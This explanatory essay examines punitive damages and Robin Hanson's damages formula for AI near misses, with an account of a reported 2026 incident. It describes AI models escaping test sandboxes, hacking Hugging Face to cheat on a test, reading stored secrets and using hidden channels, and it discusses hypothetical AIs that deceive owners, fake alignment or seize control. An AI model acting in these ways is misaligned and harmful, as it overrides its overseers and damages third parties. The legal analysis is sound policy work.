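# Punitive damages and liability rules for AI developers whose systems might trigger an intelligence explosion

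## Intelligence explosions, civil liability and why compensation falls short

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Researchers disagree about whether one will happen and how fast it would be. Many who expect one also fear that humans would lose control of the resulting systems.

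A few economists and lawyers think that ordinary lawsuits could lower that risk. Suppose an AI system causes an accident with limited harm, and the accident shows that the system could have improved itself out of human control. Under their proposals, the company responsible would pay for the harm and also pay large punitive damages, which a court awards to a victim beyond the actual loss to punish or deter. Most of these proposals concern American law, which uses punitive damages far more than other legal systems do.

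The case for charging a company for a disaster that did not occur depends on what the disaster is supposed to be, and on why the usual rule, that people pay for the harm they do, fails when the harm is large enough.

### How AI could speed up AI

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could then design a machine better than itself, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which others call "fast takeoff" or "foom". An editor's note at the start of Naam's sceptical essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) says that belief in an intelligence explosion is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety.

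The present-day version of Good's argument requires only a machine that is skilled at AI research, not one that surpasses everyone at everything. AI systems would first take over the work of AI researchers, which is largely writing code, running experiments and devising better ways to train models. A company could then run as many copies of those systems as its computers allow, whereas it cannot duplicate its best researcher. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. This larger workforce would then build better AI systems, which would do the next round of research better than their predecessors did.

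In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research and engineering that makes it or its successors more capable, over repeated rounds. An intelligence explosion would follow if the rounds came faster and faster, until years of progress fit into months.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which produces better software and so better AI. It holds the supply of computing power fixed and lets only the software improve. A loop through software alone could run faster than one that needed new hardware, because chip factories take years to build.

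Self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first round of AI-made improvements raises ability by 10%. If each later round brings half the gain of the one before (5%, then 2.5%, and so on), ability levels off about 21% above where it started. An explosion could happen only if the gains don't shrink this way, for example if each round brings slightly more than the one before, because ability then has no such ceiling.

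Doubters think the first case is the normal one. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a blog essay, gives the example of a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in developing a process that is 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and leaves nothing to fund the next improvement. The essay also points out that teachers train other teachers without runaway growth in the quality of teaching. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the argument for an explosion relies on copying AI systems, and nobody can copy a good teacher a million times overnight.

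Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, raises a more practical objection. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he calls the idea nonsense because a system cannot keep improving itself unless it can also improve its training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in the real world. Hardware and testing are real bottlenecks. Forethought's model partly accounts for them by including computing power for experiments as one of its two inputs and holding it fixed. GovAI answers that evidence, which is indeed only preliminary, suggests the loop could overcome such frictions, including diminishing returns to research and tasks that are hard to automate.

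Recent developments in training, however, count against Bentley's view. The AI company Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI. The Romanian news service Știrile ProTV reported in *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, but called that estimate uncertain. It added that AI could not yet make very large contributions to the key stages of training entirely on its own.

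Fast progress is not in itself an injury to anyone and might bring cures and cheap energy, but people fear losing control of the systems behind it. In the scenario that the economist Robin Hanson describes in *Foom Liability* (2023), a system tasked with improving itself makes a huge and secret advance, and its values shift as it grows. By the time its owners notice anything wrong, it can hide its plans from them or resist them. Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that some of the field's best-known researchers think the world is not ready for a rapid explosion. Courts are not ready either, because a big lawsuit takes years and an explosion might take months. To do any good, liability has to work beforehand, by making companies afraid of having to pay.

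### Who pays after an accident

The relevant branch of law is tort, which covers civil wrongs, other than breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has proposed one of the schemes for AI, gives some ordinary examples in AXRP's podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, including a car crash, a punch in the face, a scratched car door, a doctor's mistake and a faulty product. If the victim sues and wins, the wrongdoer pays compensatory damages, which are meant to cover the actual loss.

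For most accidents, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A driver who was sober, attentive and within the speed limit usually owes nothing to a cyclist who swerved into the car. Some activities fall under strict liability instead. A firm that blasts rock with dynamite pays for a neighbour's cracked wall no matter how carefully it laid the charge, and the owner of a pet tiger pays for a bite no matter how good the cage was. Hanson explains that the rules differ because everyone has a fair idea of what careful driving looks like, but it is hard to judge how much care is enough with dynamite or tigers.

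Economists treat the prospect of paying damages under these two rules as a price on risk, and ask whether that price leads people to take sensible precautions. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives the example of a blasting firm whose accidents each cost its neighbours 100. The firm can take no care, moderate care or high care, and more care means fewer accidents.

| Care taken | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Neighbours' expected loss | Firm's total cost, strict liability | Firm's total cost, negligence |
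|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 6 |

An expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 15% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 15. Moderate care is best for society because precautions and expected accident losses then total 13, less than under either alternative. High care prevents more accidents, but it costs 3 more than moderate care and reduces expected losses by only 2.

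With no liability, the firm would take no care, because care costs money and the firm wouldn't have to pay for accidents. Under strict liability, the firm pays for both care and accidents, so it takes moderate care to keep its total cost down. Under negligence, it also takes moderate care if the court has set the standard at that level, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing when an accident happens.

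Both rules lead to the same behaviour in the example, but a court needs to know more to apply negligence. Under strict liability it only needs to know how large the loss was. Under negligence it must also work out how much care the firm took and how much it should have taken, which depends on what each precaution costs and how well it works. Shavell identifies firms that use new technology as a case where courts may well get this wrong. The rules also differ in the kinds of care they encourage, which would matter a good deal for AI. A court can only find a firm negligent for lacking the kinds of care that the court can observe and judge, while a firm under strict liability has reason to attend to the others too.

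Payments beyond the loss come in two forms. The first is punitive damages, which American courts award for malice, conscious disregard for other people, or otherwise outrageous conduct. Diamond (1997) points out in *Integrating Punishment and Efficiency Concerns in Punitive Damages*, a paper written with a grant from Exxon, that an accident does not qualify, even if ordinary negligence caused it. The second is the civil penalty, a fine that a government body seeks for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was harmed. A blasting firm that stores explosives in an unlicensed shed may owe one even if the explosives never go off.

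### When the wrongdoer may escape

The table assumes that the firm pays whenever it is liable for an accident. In practice, wrongdoers often don't pay. A driver may flee the scene, or a factory may release a pollutant that makes people ill years later and that nobody can trace. Some victims know who hurt them but don't sue, because the lawyers would cost more than the case is worth.

Suppose a company causes $10 million of harm and has a one in four chance of being held liable. If damages cover only the harm, it will pay $2.5 million on average. A $4 million precaution that would have prevented the harm is worth buying for society, but the company saves money by skipping it.

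The remedy is to make the company pay more on the occasions when it does lose. Write h for the harm and p for the probability that the wrongdoer is held liable. The right total is

damages = h ÷ p

because a company that pays h ÷ p with probability p pays h on average. With harm of $10 million and p of one quarter, the total is $40 million. Of that, $10 million compensates the victim and the other $30 million is punitive. A $4 million precaution now saves the company $10 million in expected payments, so it buys it.

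The punitive part grows quickly as p falls. It equals the harm when p is one in two, nine times the harm when p is one in ten, and 99 times the harm when p is one in a hundred.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, made this the basis of a general theory whose conclusion conflicts with what courts do. They argued that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They allowed an exception for people who enjoy doing harm, whose illicit gain the law may need to cancel. If a drunk driver hits a pedestrian in front of a dozen witnesses, an American jury might well add punitive damages for recklessness. On Polinsky and Shavell's account there is little need, because the driver was never going to escape liability. A court would normally award only compensation against the factory with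 the untraceable pollutant if it acted without malice, whereas Polinsky and Shavell would multiply the damages.

They limit the extra damages to cases where the firm might have escaped liability because a firm that had no chance of escape, and still pays more than the harm it does, will take precautions that cost more than they save or give up useful work. Shavell's example is a construction firm whose blasting is almost certain to cause some damage. If courts charged it extra because the damage was so likely, it might switch to a slower, more expensive way of digging even where blasting was best. The formula also needs a minor correction because it assumes that companies care only about averages. A smaller multiple is enough to deter a company that dislikes large gambles.

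Whether punitive damages deter companies in practice is much less clear than the algebra. In *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, Viscusi (1998) compared American states that allow them with states that do not, on measures including accident rates, chemical spills and injuries from medical malpractice, and found no significant deterrent effect. That finding applies to the erratic awards juries make, and no state has tried setting awards by dividing harm by p. Still, it should lower confidence that bigger awards make firms safer. Polinsky and Shavell also have doubts about deterrence, because when a corporation pays, its shareholders and customers often bear the cost, and the employees who made the bad decision may bear very little of it.

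### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

The formula also assumes that the defendant can pay. A defendant who cannot pay what a court might award is "judgment-proof". People usually see this as a problem for the victims, but Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that it also changes how the wrongdoer behaves before any accident.

Someone with $30,000 in assets loses all of it whether they cause $30,000 or $100,000 of harm, so they have no financial reason to work harder to avoid the worse accident.

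In Shavell's model, a party spends x on care, and an accident causing loss L happens with probability p(x). The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. But a risk-neutral party whose assets y are smaller than L can lose at most y, so it minimizes x + p(x)y. The smaller y is relative to L, the less the party spends on care, and with few enough assets it spends nothing.

The model can be applied to an AI developer worth $50 billion that is about to release a system with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. A disaster that killed 100,000 people would cause that much harm if each life is valued at about $10 million, the figure American regulators use, as AXRP host Daniel Filan mentions in the interview with Weil. The release creates expected harm of $10 billion. The firm can lose at most its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion, one twentieth of the expected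 harm it imposes on everyone else.

Suppose an AI developer's engineers find a safeguard that would halve the risk at a cost of $1 billion. The safeguard is worth $5 billion to the world, but it would reduce the firm's expected liability payments by only $0.25 billion, so a firm that considers only its own finances would reject it.

Multiplying the damages does not help when the firm cannot pay them. If damages rise from $1 trillion to $4 trillion, a firm worth $50 billion still loses only $50 billion. A larger firm has more to lose, but even one worth $500 billion would face only half the expected harm in the $1 trillion case. Most of an AI company's value also comes from the profit investors expect it to make later, and much of that value would vanish on the day of the disaster, leaving less to compensate victims.

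Negligence has an unexpected advantage here, which Shavell proves in general terms. If the safeguard cost only $0.3 billion, a firm under strict liability would still refuse it, because it would save the firm only $0.25 billion. Under a negligence rule that counts the safeguard as reasonable care, the firm would install it, because doing so would free it from liability and save the full $0.5 billion. At $1 billion, the firm would not install the safeguard under either rule. Strict liability therefore works less well than negligence when a defendant cannot pay full damages, although it works better when the court lacks information. Negligence has this advantage only if the court knows that the safeguard exists and what it does.

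Limited ability to pay weakens the incentive to prevent catastrophes more than the incentive to prevent small accidents. Shavell gives the example of a nuclear power plant owner deciding whether to pay for an extra concrete shell around the reactor. The owner has good reason to prevent small leaks, because it would have to pay for them in full. The shell matters only if the core ruptures, and the losses would then far exceed anything the owner could pay. An AI company is in much the same position. It has good reason to fix faults that produce frequent, ordinary claims, but little financial reason to spend on keeping control of a system that is improving itself, because that spending matters only in a disaster that would bankrupt the company anyway.

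Shavell lists several possible fixes, among them compulsory insurance, a minimum level of assets, liability for parent companies, safety regulation and criminal penalties. Each helps in some cases, but none solves the problem completely. Safety regulation works before any accident, because firms cannot operate without taking the required steps, but it is limited by the regulator's knowledge of what to require. The fixes that work through damages still depend on there being a court to hear the claim after the disaster.

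Weil drops that assumption. In the AXRP interview, he groups together harms for which no one could collect compensation in practice. A disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company and exceed any plausible insurance coverage. A worse one could stop the legal system from working. Human extinction is the extreme case, since no one would be left to sue or be sued. Weil concedes that the company's managers have a personal reason to avoid extinction, since they would die too, but he argues that people give far less weight to their own death than society should give to eight billion deaths and the loss of every future generation.

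Extinction makes p zero in the formula, so dividing harm by p gives no amount that a court could award.

### Charging before the catastrophe

Because damages may be impossible to collect after a catastrophe, Hanson and Weil both propose collecting them earlier, for accidents small enough that the company survives and the victims can sue. They have in mind near misses, in which the harm is limited but could plausibly have become catastrophic. Hanson reasons that a full disaster requires many things to go wrong together, so cases in which only some of them go wrong should be much more common. For instance, an AI system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners' control without being capable enough to do much with its freedom.

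In the earlier example, a firm with $50 billion releases a system that has a 1% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. If the release also has a 50% chance of causing a near miss, and a court adds $20 billion to the damages whenever a near miss happens, the firm's expected extra payment is $10 billion, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. The firm has enough money to pay the $20 billion. It also now has a financial reason to buy the $1 billion safeguard. If the safeguard halves the chance of both a near miss and a disaster, it saves the firm $5 billion in expected extra damages, which equals the expected harm it prevents.

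Punitive damages for near misses deter a disaster only if the same safeguards prevent both. A safeguard that prevented the disaster but left near misses as frequent as before would save the firm almost nothing, and a firm might find cheap ways to suppress near misses that did nothing about the disaster. The damages also depend on how often near misses happen. If the chance of one were one in twenty instead of one in two, the court would have to add $200 billion to each award, four times what the firm owns, which would make the firm judgment-proof again. Someone also has to decide how close a given accident came to catastrophe and turn that judgment into a sum of money, a problem for which Hanson offers a one-line answer.

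## Robin Hanson's formula for multiplying damages

Hanson's rule starts from the harm an accident caused and multiplies it once for every warning sign the accident showed. Under one set of illustrative numbers used below, a company whose AI system caused $10 million of harm would owe $33 million with one warning sign and $72 billion with eight.

Hanson proposed the rule in *Foom Liability* as a compromise. He is less worried than some about an imminent AI catastrophe, but he dislikes policies that make sense only if a particular estimate of the risk is right, even his own. He wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk of an intelligence explosion is high and little harm if it is low. Damages for near misses seem to fit, because only companies whose systems come close to disaster would pay them. Some readers feared that the rule would slow innovation. Hanson replied that if near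 misses are rare, lawsuits will be too, and the effect on the industry will be modest.

### The scenario and its near misses

Hanson's scenario of a self-improving system that escapes its owners' control depends on several conditions holding at once. The system's innovation has to be useful across a very wide range of tasks and keep producing rapid gains while the system's ability grows by many orders of magnitude. It also has to stay secret, because rivals would otherwise copy it and no single system would pull far ahead.

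Along the way the system somehow becomes an agent, meaning it pursues goals, and its values change radically. Its owners either notice nothing worrying or fail to act on what they notice until they can no longer stop it. It then keeps growing and kills everyone.

Because the story has so many parts, Hanson expects near misses to far outnumber catastrophes. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe requires five separate failures, each with an independent one-in-three chance of happening. All five happen in 1 case out of 243, while exactly three or four happen in 50. If the company has to pay for those 50 cases, it will take precautions that also make the one catastrophe less likely.

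The failures may not be independent, though. A system clever enough to hide its plans may also be clever enough to wait. An essay in the magazine Noema describes a system that might pretend to serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to break free of human control. In that case there would be few near misses for which to award damages.

Hanson proposes strict liability for AI systems that might trigger an intelligence explosion, because the right level of care is as hard to judge for them as it is for dynamite. Courts would add punitive damages, and companies at substantial risk of being sued would have to carry liability insurance to prove that they could pay.

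### The formula

The damages are

D = (M + H) × F^N

where

- D is the total the company owes
- H is the harm the victims suffered
- M is a fixed sum of money, greater than zero
- F is a multiplier, greater than one
- N is the number of conditions, out of a list of eight, that contributed to causing the harm.

Hanson names the eight conditions in a few words each and does not define them. In substance they are:

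- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could work on a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people on purpose
- its owners were negligent in monitoring it
- its values changed a great deal
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property, presumably from someone other than its owner.

A condition counts toward N only if it contributed to the harm. If a self-improving system crashes a delivery drone because of a faulty sensor, its self-improvement does not count.

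Hanson does not specify values for M and F. The table sets M at $1 million and shows the total for two values of F and two sizes of harm.

| Conditions (N) | Harm $10 million, F = 3 | Harm $10 million, F = 2 | Harm $10,000, F = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 million | $22 million | $3 million |
| 2 | $99 million | $44 million | $9 million |
| 5 | $2.7 billion | $352 million | $245 million |
| 8 | $72 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |

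The choice of F matters little when an accident meets one or two conditions, but a lot when it meets all eight. At N = 8, lowering F from 3 to 2 divides the total by about 26.

M matters when an alarming accident happens to do very little damage. Without it, a system that met all eight conditions but did only $10,000 of harm would cost its owner $66 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. With M at $1 million, the total is about a hundred times higher. When the harm is $10 million, the same M raises the total by only a tenth.

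Leaving M aside, multiplying the harm by F^N is the same as dividing it by a probability of 1/F^N. This connects the formula to Polinsky and Shavell's rule, which divides the harm by the chance that the wrongdoer is held liable. With F = 3, the company pays as though it were held liable for only one such accident in nine when two conditions are met, and one in 6,561 when all eight are.

Hanson doesn't explain why each condition should multiply the damages instead of adding a fixed amount, but his near-miss argument suggests a reason. Suppose a catastrophe needs all eight conditions, and each condition missing from an accident had a one in three chance of being present. An accident with five conditions would have had a one in 27 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and an accident with six would have had a one in nine chance. Each additional condition triples the chance, so it should also triple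 the charge for the risk.

But on that reasoning, only the charge for the risk should grow with N. Hanson also multiplies the actual harm, the size of which may be largely luck. Suppose one escaped system wipes out $1 million of data and another, with the same conditions, wipes out $100 million. The second company would owe about 50 times as much as the first, although both systems came equally close to catastrophe.

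### Counting the conditions

With F = 3, each additional condition a court finds triples the damages. In the $10 million example, the difference between five conditions and six is $5.3 billion. But most of the conditions are matters of degree, an objection Weil raises in the AXRP interview with Filan. A court would have to decide, for example, whether an AI system that wrote a tenth of the code used to train its successor is self-improving, and how far a system's values must move before they have changed greatly.

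A court could refine the formula in two ways, though each would give the two sides another number to dispute. N does not have to be a whole number, so the court could count a half-met condition as half, which at F = 3 would multiply the damages by about 1.7 instead of 3. It could also give each condition its own multiplier instead of weighting them all equally, with a large one for an AI that fights its owners and a small one for an AI with a wide scope of tasks.

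Equal weights are a problem because some conditions are much more common than others. Many commercial AI products are now agents that handle a wide range of tasks, which meets two of the conditions. Suppose one of them places a mistaken order that costs a customer $2,000, and a court finds that both features contributed. With M at $1 million and F at 3, the company owes about $9 million. That is hard to reconcile with Hanson's aim of a policy that costs little if the risk is low.

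Daniel Filan, in *Why I like AI doom liability*, suggests limiting such lawsuits to large enough disasters, to keep out frivolous claims. That would exclude the mistaken order, but also the alarming accident that did $10,000 of harm, which is the kind of case M is meant to cover. Requiring at least three conditions would exclude the mistaken order and still allow a lawsuit over the accident.

The list also has no condition for secrecy or speed, although the system in Hanson's scenario makes a secret and sudden leap in capability. A system that slowly tunes itself while its engineers watch therefore counts as self-improving just as much as one that becomes ten times more capable in a week.

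Some conditions are likely to occur together. An AI agent that secretly copies itself to another company's server and lies to its operators about it could be found to have deceived them, fought its owners for control and stolen property, which would multiply the damages by 27. If deception almost always accompanies a fight for control, finding deception too adds little evidence of how close the accident came to catastrophe, and multiplying the damages again for it is unjustified.

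Negligent monitoring differs from the other seven conditions because it describes the owner's conduct. Strict liability is supposed to spare courts from deciding how much care was enough, but counting this condition would require them to decide how much monitoring was enough. One argument for including it is that it rewards proper monitoring. With F = 3, a company that can show it monitored its system properly cuts its damages by two thirds, saving $1.8 billion at N = 5. One reader proposed a similar reward, halving the penalty for a company that had passed an outside safety audit.

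Another reader pointed out that the exponent gives both sides a reason to fight over what counts as one accident. Suppose two incidents each cause $10 million of harm and involve two conditions, with no condition in common. The company pays $198 million in total if they are separate cases, but $1.7 billion if they are a single case with $20 million of harm and four conditions. The reader imagined an AI agent causing market chaos in Los Angeles so that it can buy property there cheaply, while contaminated water drives people out of Seattle. The victims would argue that these were parts of one plan, and the company would argue that they were a coincidence.

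The same reader worried that AI agents would learn to spread the conditions among themselves. Suppose an agent with a wide scope of tasks also improves itself, deceives people, fights its owners and steals, and all six conditions contribute to $10 million of harm. The damages are $8 billion. If two such agents do the same harm together, each might be responsible for half of it and for two of the last four conditions. Each case then has $5 million of harm and four conditions, and the damages total less than $1 billion. A court could prevent this reduction by counting the conditions across all the systems involved in an event, but Hanson's post has no rule about that, and the agents might belong to different companies.

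All this weakens the main practical reason for having a formula. Weil says Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Daniel Filan sees a trade-off between a formula that tracks the risk closely but is hard to apply and a cruder one that is easier to apply and so more predictable. He thinks Hanson's is somewhat more predictable than leaving the matter to a jury, but he isn't sure by how much. The arithmetic is predictable once N is known, but if two juries look at the same accident and one finds four conditions while the other finds six, the second award is nine times the first.

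Workers' compensation is a more predictable scheme. It pays a fixed amount for each type of injury, and skilled lawyers have little opportunity to change that amount, according to a commenter on John Wentworth's post *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*. A great change in values is much harder to recognise than an injury such as a broken arm.

### Choosing M and F

Hanson hoped that people who liked the general idea could then argue only about M and F. Someone who doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen could ask for a small M and an F barely above one. With F at 1.1, even an accident with all eight conditions and $10 million of harm would lead to an award of only $24 million. Someone who expected an intelligence explosion would want F to be 3 or more. People would therefore bring the disagreement about risk that Hanson wanted to keep out of policy into the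 choice of F. Raising F by a fifth, from 2.5 to 3, increases the eight-condition award from $17 billion to $72 billion.

Legislators could set F by working backwards from the penalty they want. In the earlier example of a firm worth $50 billion, a $20 billion charge for a near miss made the firm face the full expected cost of a trillion-dollar disaster. F would have to be about 2.6 to produce that charge for a $10 million accident that met all eight conditions. But the $20 billion figure assumed a 50% chance of a near miss, and nobody knows the real chance. If it were one in twenty, the charge would have to be $200 billion and F about 3.4.

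Even an F that suits one accident would not suit another. If F were set to produce $20 billion in damages for the $10 million accident, a $100 million accident with the same conditions would cost the firm $184 billion, far more than it is worth.

Peter McCluskey, who would rather have governments set the amount of insurance that AI companies must carry, admits in *Foom Liability* that it feels arbitrary to put numbers on many of the accidents he can imagine. In one of them, an AI uses hacking and blackmail to gain apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, but someone shuts it down before it clearly harms innocent people. McCluskey guesses the penalty should be about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten.

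Hanson's formula can produce an award in that range. Suppose the AI's blackmail and hacking cost its victims $100,000. With M at $1 million and F at 3, the company would owe $7.2 billion if the court found that all eight conditions were met, and $267 million if it found that five were. If nobody suffered a loss, the company would owe nothing, even if the AI came close to launching the missiles.

### Harm, risk and who receives the money

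The need for a victim confused some readers. One objected that M cannot be greater than zero, because everyone would then owe money before doing anything. Another, commenting on McCluskey's LessWrong post *Foom Liability*, complained that liability is for harms, not risks. The only penalties he knew of for near misses were regulatory fines, as with tobacco and pollution, and he thought it would be simpler for the government to prevent the risky behaviour directly.

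A second LessWrong reader answered that the same carelessness can lead to both small and large harms. A company that lets its AI system send emails without limits or monitoring makes automated scams possible, and might also enable a pandemic engineered by AI. The scam victims could sue. The reader then quoted Hanson's definition of a near miss, which he gave in reply to a question on his blog. It requires that someone caused a hurt to another person that they had a duty to avoid, that an AI was involved in causing it, and that at least one of the eight conditions was present.

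That led the first reader to conclude that the rule would add liability to harms people could already sue over, and he dropped most of his opposition. It also answers the complaint about M, since a company owes M only after it has hurt somebody.

The objection is still partly right, because almost all the damages are a charge for risk, even though a lawsuit cannot begin without harm. In the example with five conditions, the victims lost $10 million and the company pays $2.7 billion, so more than 99% of the damages are for harm that did not happen.

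In an ordinary American lawsuit, the victims would receive that money. A commenter on Wentworth's post warned that letting people collect more than they lost creates a "being harmed bounty". Someone who stood to receive $2.7 billion for a $10 million loss would have little reason to avoid the accident and might even help cause it.

In June 2024, Hanson added a sentence to his post saying that the people harmed should get not much more than D, and that the rest should go to a much more diffuse recipient. He presumably meant H, since D is the whole sum and paying it to them would leave nothing for anyone else. He does not name the recipient, but a public treasury would fit.

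The change would largely remove the bounty, but it would also give victims less reason to prove the conditions. Their compensation for the $10 million loss does not depend on N. Showing that a system deceived its owners or changed its values would require expensive experts, and most of the benefit would go to somebody else. Victims would therefore need to keep enough of the extra money to cover the cost of proving the conditions.

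Readers also noted that a company that caught its own AI trying to escape would have a strong reason to hide it. The reply on Hanson's blog was that companies can't be sure which near misses will be discovered, so the fear of paying damages for those that are gives them a reason to prevent them all. This deterrent works only if a fair share of near misses are discovered.

Hanson's proposal won some support from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if people build it with anything like current methods. *Foom Liability* quotes his response: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." That condition is demanding, because if only some countries adopted the rule, a company could train its riskiest systems in the others, and a disaster there would not stay within their borders.

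Malo Bourgon, who heads the same institute, was more reserved about liability in general when he later spoke to Canadian parliamentarians. He called it a useful tool that did not resolve his larger concerns, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He thought rules written for particular industries fit general-purpose AI badly, since a system that helps discover drugs can also hack computers. Hanson's formula avoids this problem because its eight conditions are the same in every industry.

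## Who would be liable, and whether fault must be proved

Hanson's multiplier applies to damages that a company already owes, so the victim first has to win an ordinary lawsuit. Hanson would make that easier by applying strict liability to any system that might trigger an intelligence explosion. American courts have not settled whether they would apply strict liability to such systems, and most of the other claims open to a victim depend on a human having done something wrong.

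The question became practical in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company never planned to release. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI turned off safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, according to its 21 July statement (OpenAI, 2026). It ran the test in an environment it believed was isolated. The models found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

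Hugging Face detected the intruder without knowing whose it was. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI's statement, reported that an AI agent had reached some internal datasets and several of the credentials the company's services use. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and it told law enforcement.

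OpenAI's longer technical report followed in late August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

According to these accounts, the models were working toward a test score and were not improving themselves. But the incident arguably meets several of Hanson's eight conditions, because agents with a wide range of abilities took things that belonged to someone else, and the agents' owner failed to stop them.

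Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations after an outside partner left a supposedly sealed test environment connected to the internet. Two of the three learned of it only when Anthropic contacted them, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. An opinion piece in Common Dreams notes that Google admitted its Gemini model had hacked three companies. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of its 122 test sessions.

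Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff because it suffered the loss. It has shown no sign of suing, however, and its chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI for working with the company.

### Claims that need a human wrongdoer

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have to pay, because an employer is liable for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them well. But Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that an AI model is neither an employee nor a legal person that can commit a tort.

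Legislators could extend the rule to AI systems, but it would fail in the worst cases. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which pays when its bouncer is too rough with a customer but not when he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The models that hacked Hugging Face resembled the rough bouncer, because they were pursuing the high score OpenAI had set as their goal. A system that acted on a goal it had accidentally acquired in training would be more like the bouncer who left his post, and its developer would probably owe nothing. In Hanson's scenario, the system's values change radically before it escapes, so the rule would not make the company liable in the case he worries about.

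An online post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes a broader rule that avoids this gap. Everything an AI system did would count as an act of the company deploying it. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it, even if nobody at the company did. Courts have no experience judging an AI's intent, though an agent's written reasoning would give them some evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), one complaint against OpenAI cites METR's finding that some agents had described their own conduct as unethical and outside the scope of the test.

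The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims of hacking sue for their losses. But it covers people who "intentionally" enter a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the models to enter Hugging Face's systems.

California's computer crime law is a little more promising, because it also covers anyone who knowingly causes unauthorised access. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, relied on the law when it sued OpenAI on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the group alleges OpenAI's staff either knew what was happening or were wilfully blind to it, meaning they deliberately avoided finding out.

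LASST also cites AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not give anyone a new ground for suing. LASST still has to prove that somebody at OpenAI knew, and defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how much of the fault was theirs.

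Another problem for the group is that it wasn't the victim of the break-in. To show its own injury, it says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing people about the break-in instead of doing other work. It seeks an injunction, not damages, so even if it wins, there will be no award for a court to multiply. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. American courts have long let bystanders sue, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes. Mondaq's article therefore goes too far in ruling out product liability because Hugging Face had not bought or used anything. The more serious difficulty is that OpenAI never sold or released the research prototype, which its report identified as the main driver of the break-in. Courts also disagree about whether software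 is a product. A European Union directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make claims over defective commercial AI software easier there.

### What Hugging Face could prove about OpenAI's care

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this caused Hugging Face's loss. Weil, writing within days of OpenAI's first statement, thought that might be quite difficult. Hugging Face's best argument was that OpenAI should not have weakened the models' safeguards. But knowing what a model can do without them is valuable, and OpenAI had taken other precautions. It had forbidden this kind of conduct, trained its models to obey and restricted their access to the network.

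OpenAI's August report makes the claim look much stronger. About six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission and communicating through a channel they were not meant to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. According to LASST's complaint, OpenAI took the compromised software offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, three days before the agents began to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round restrictions. It conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

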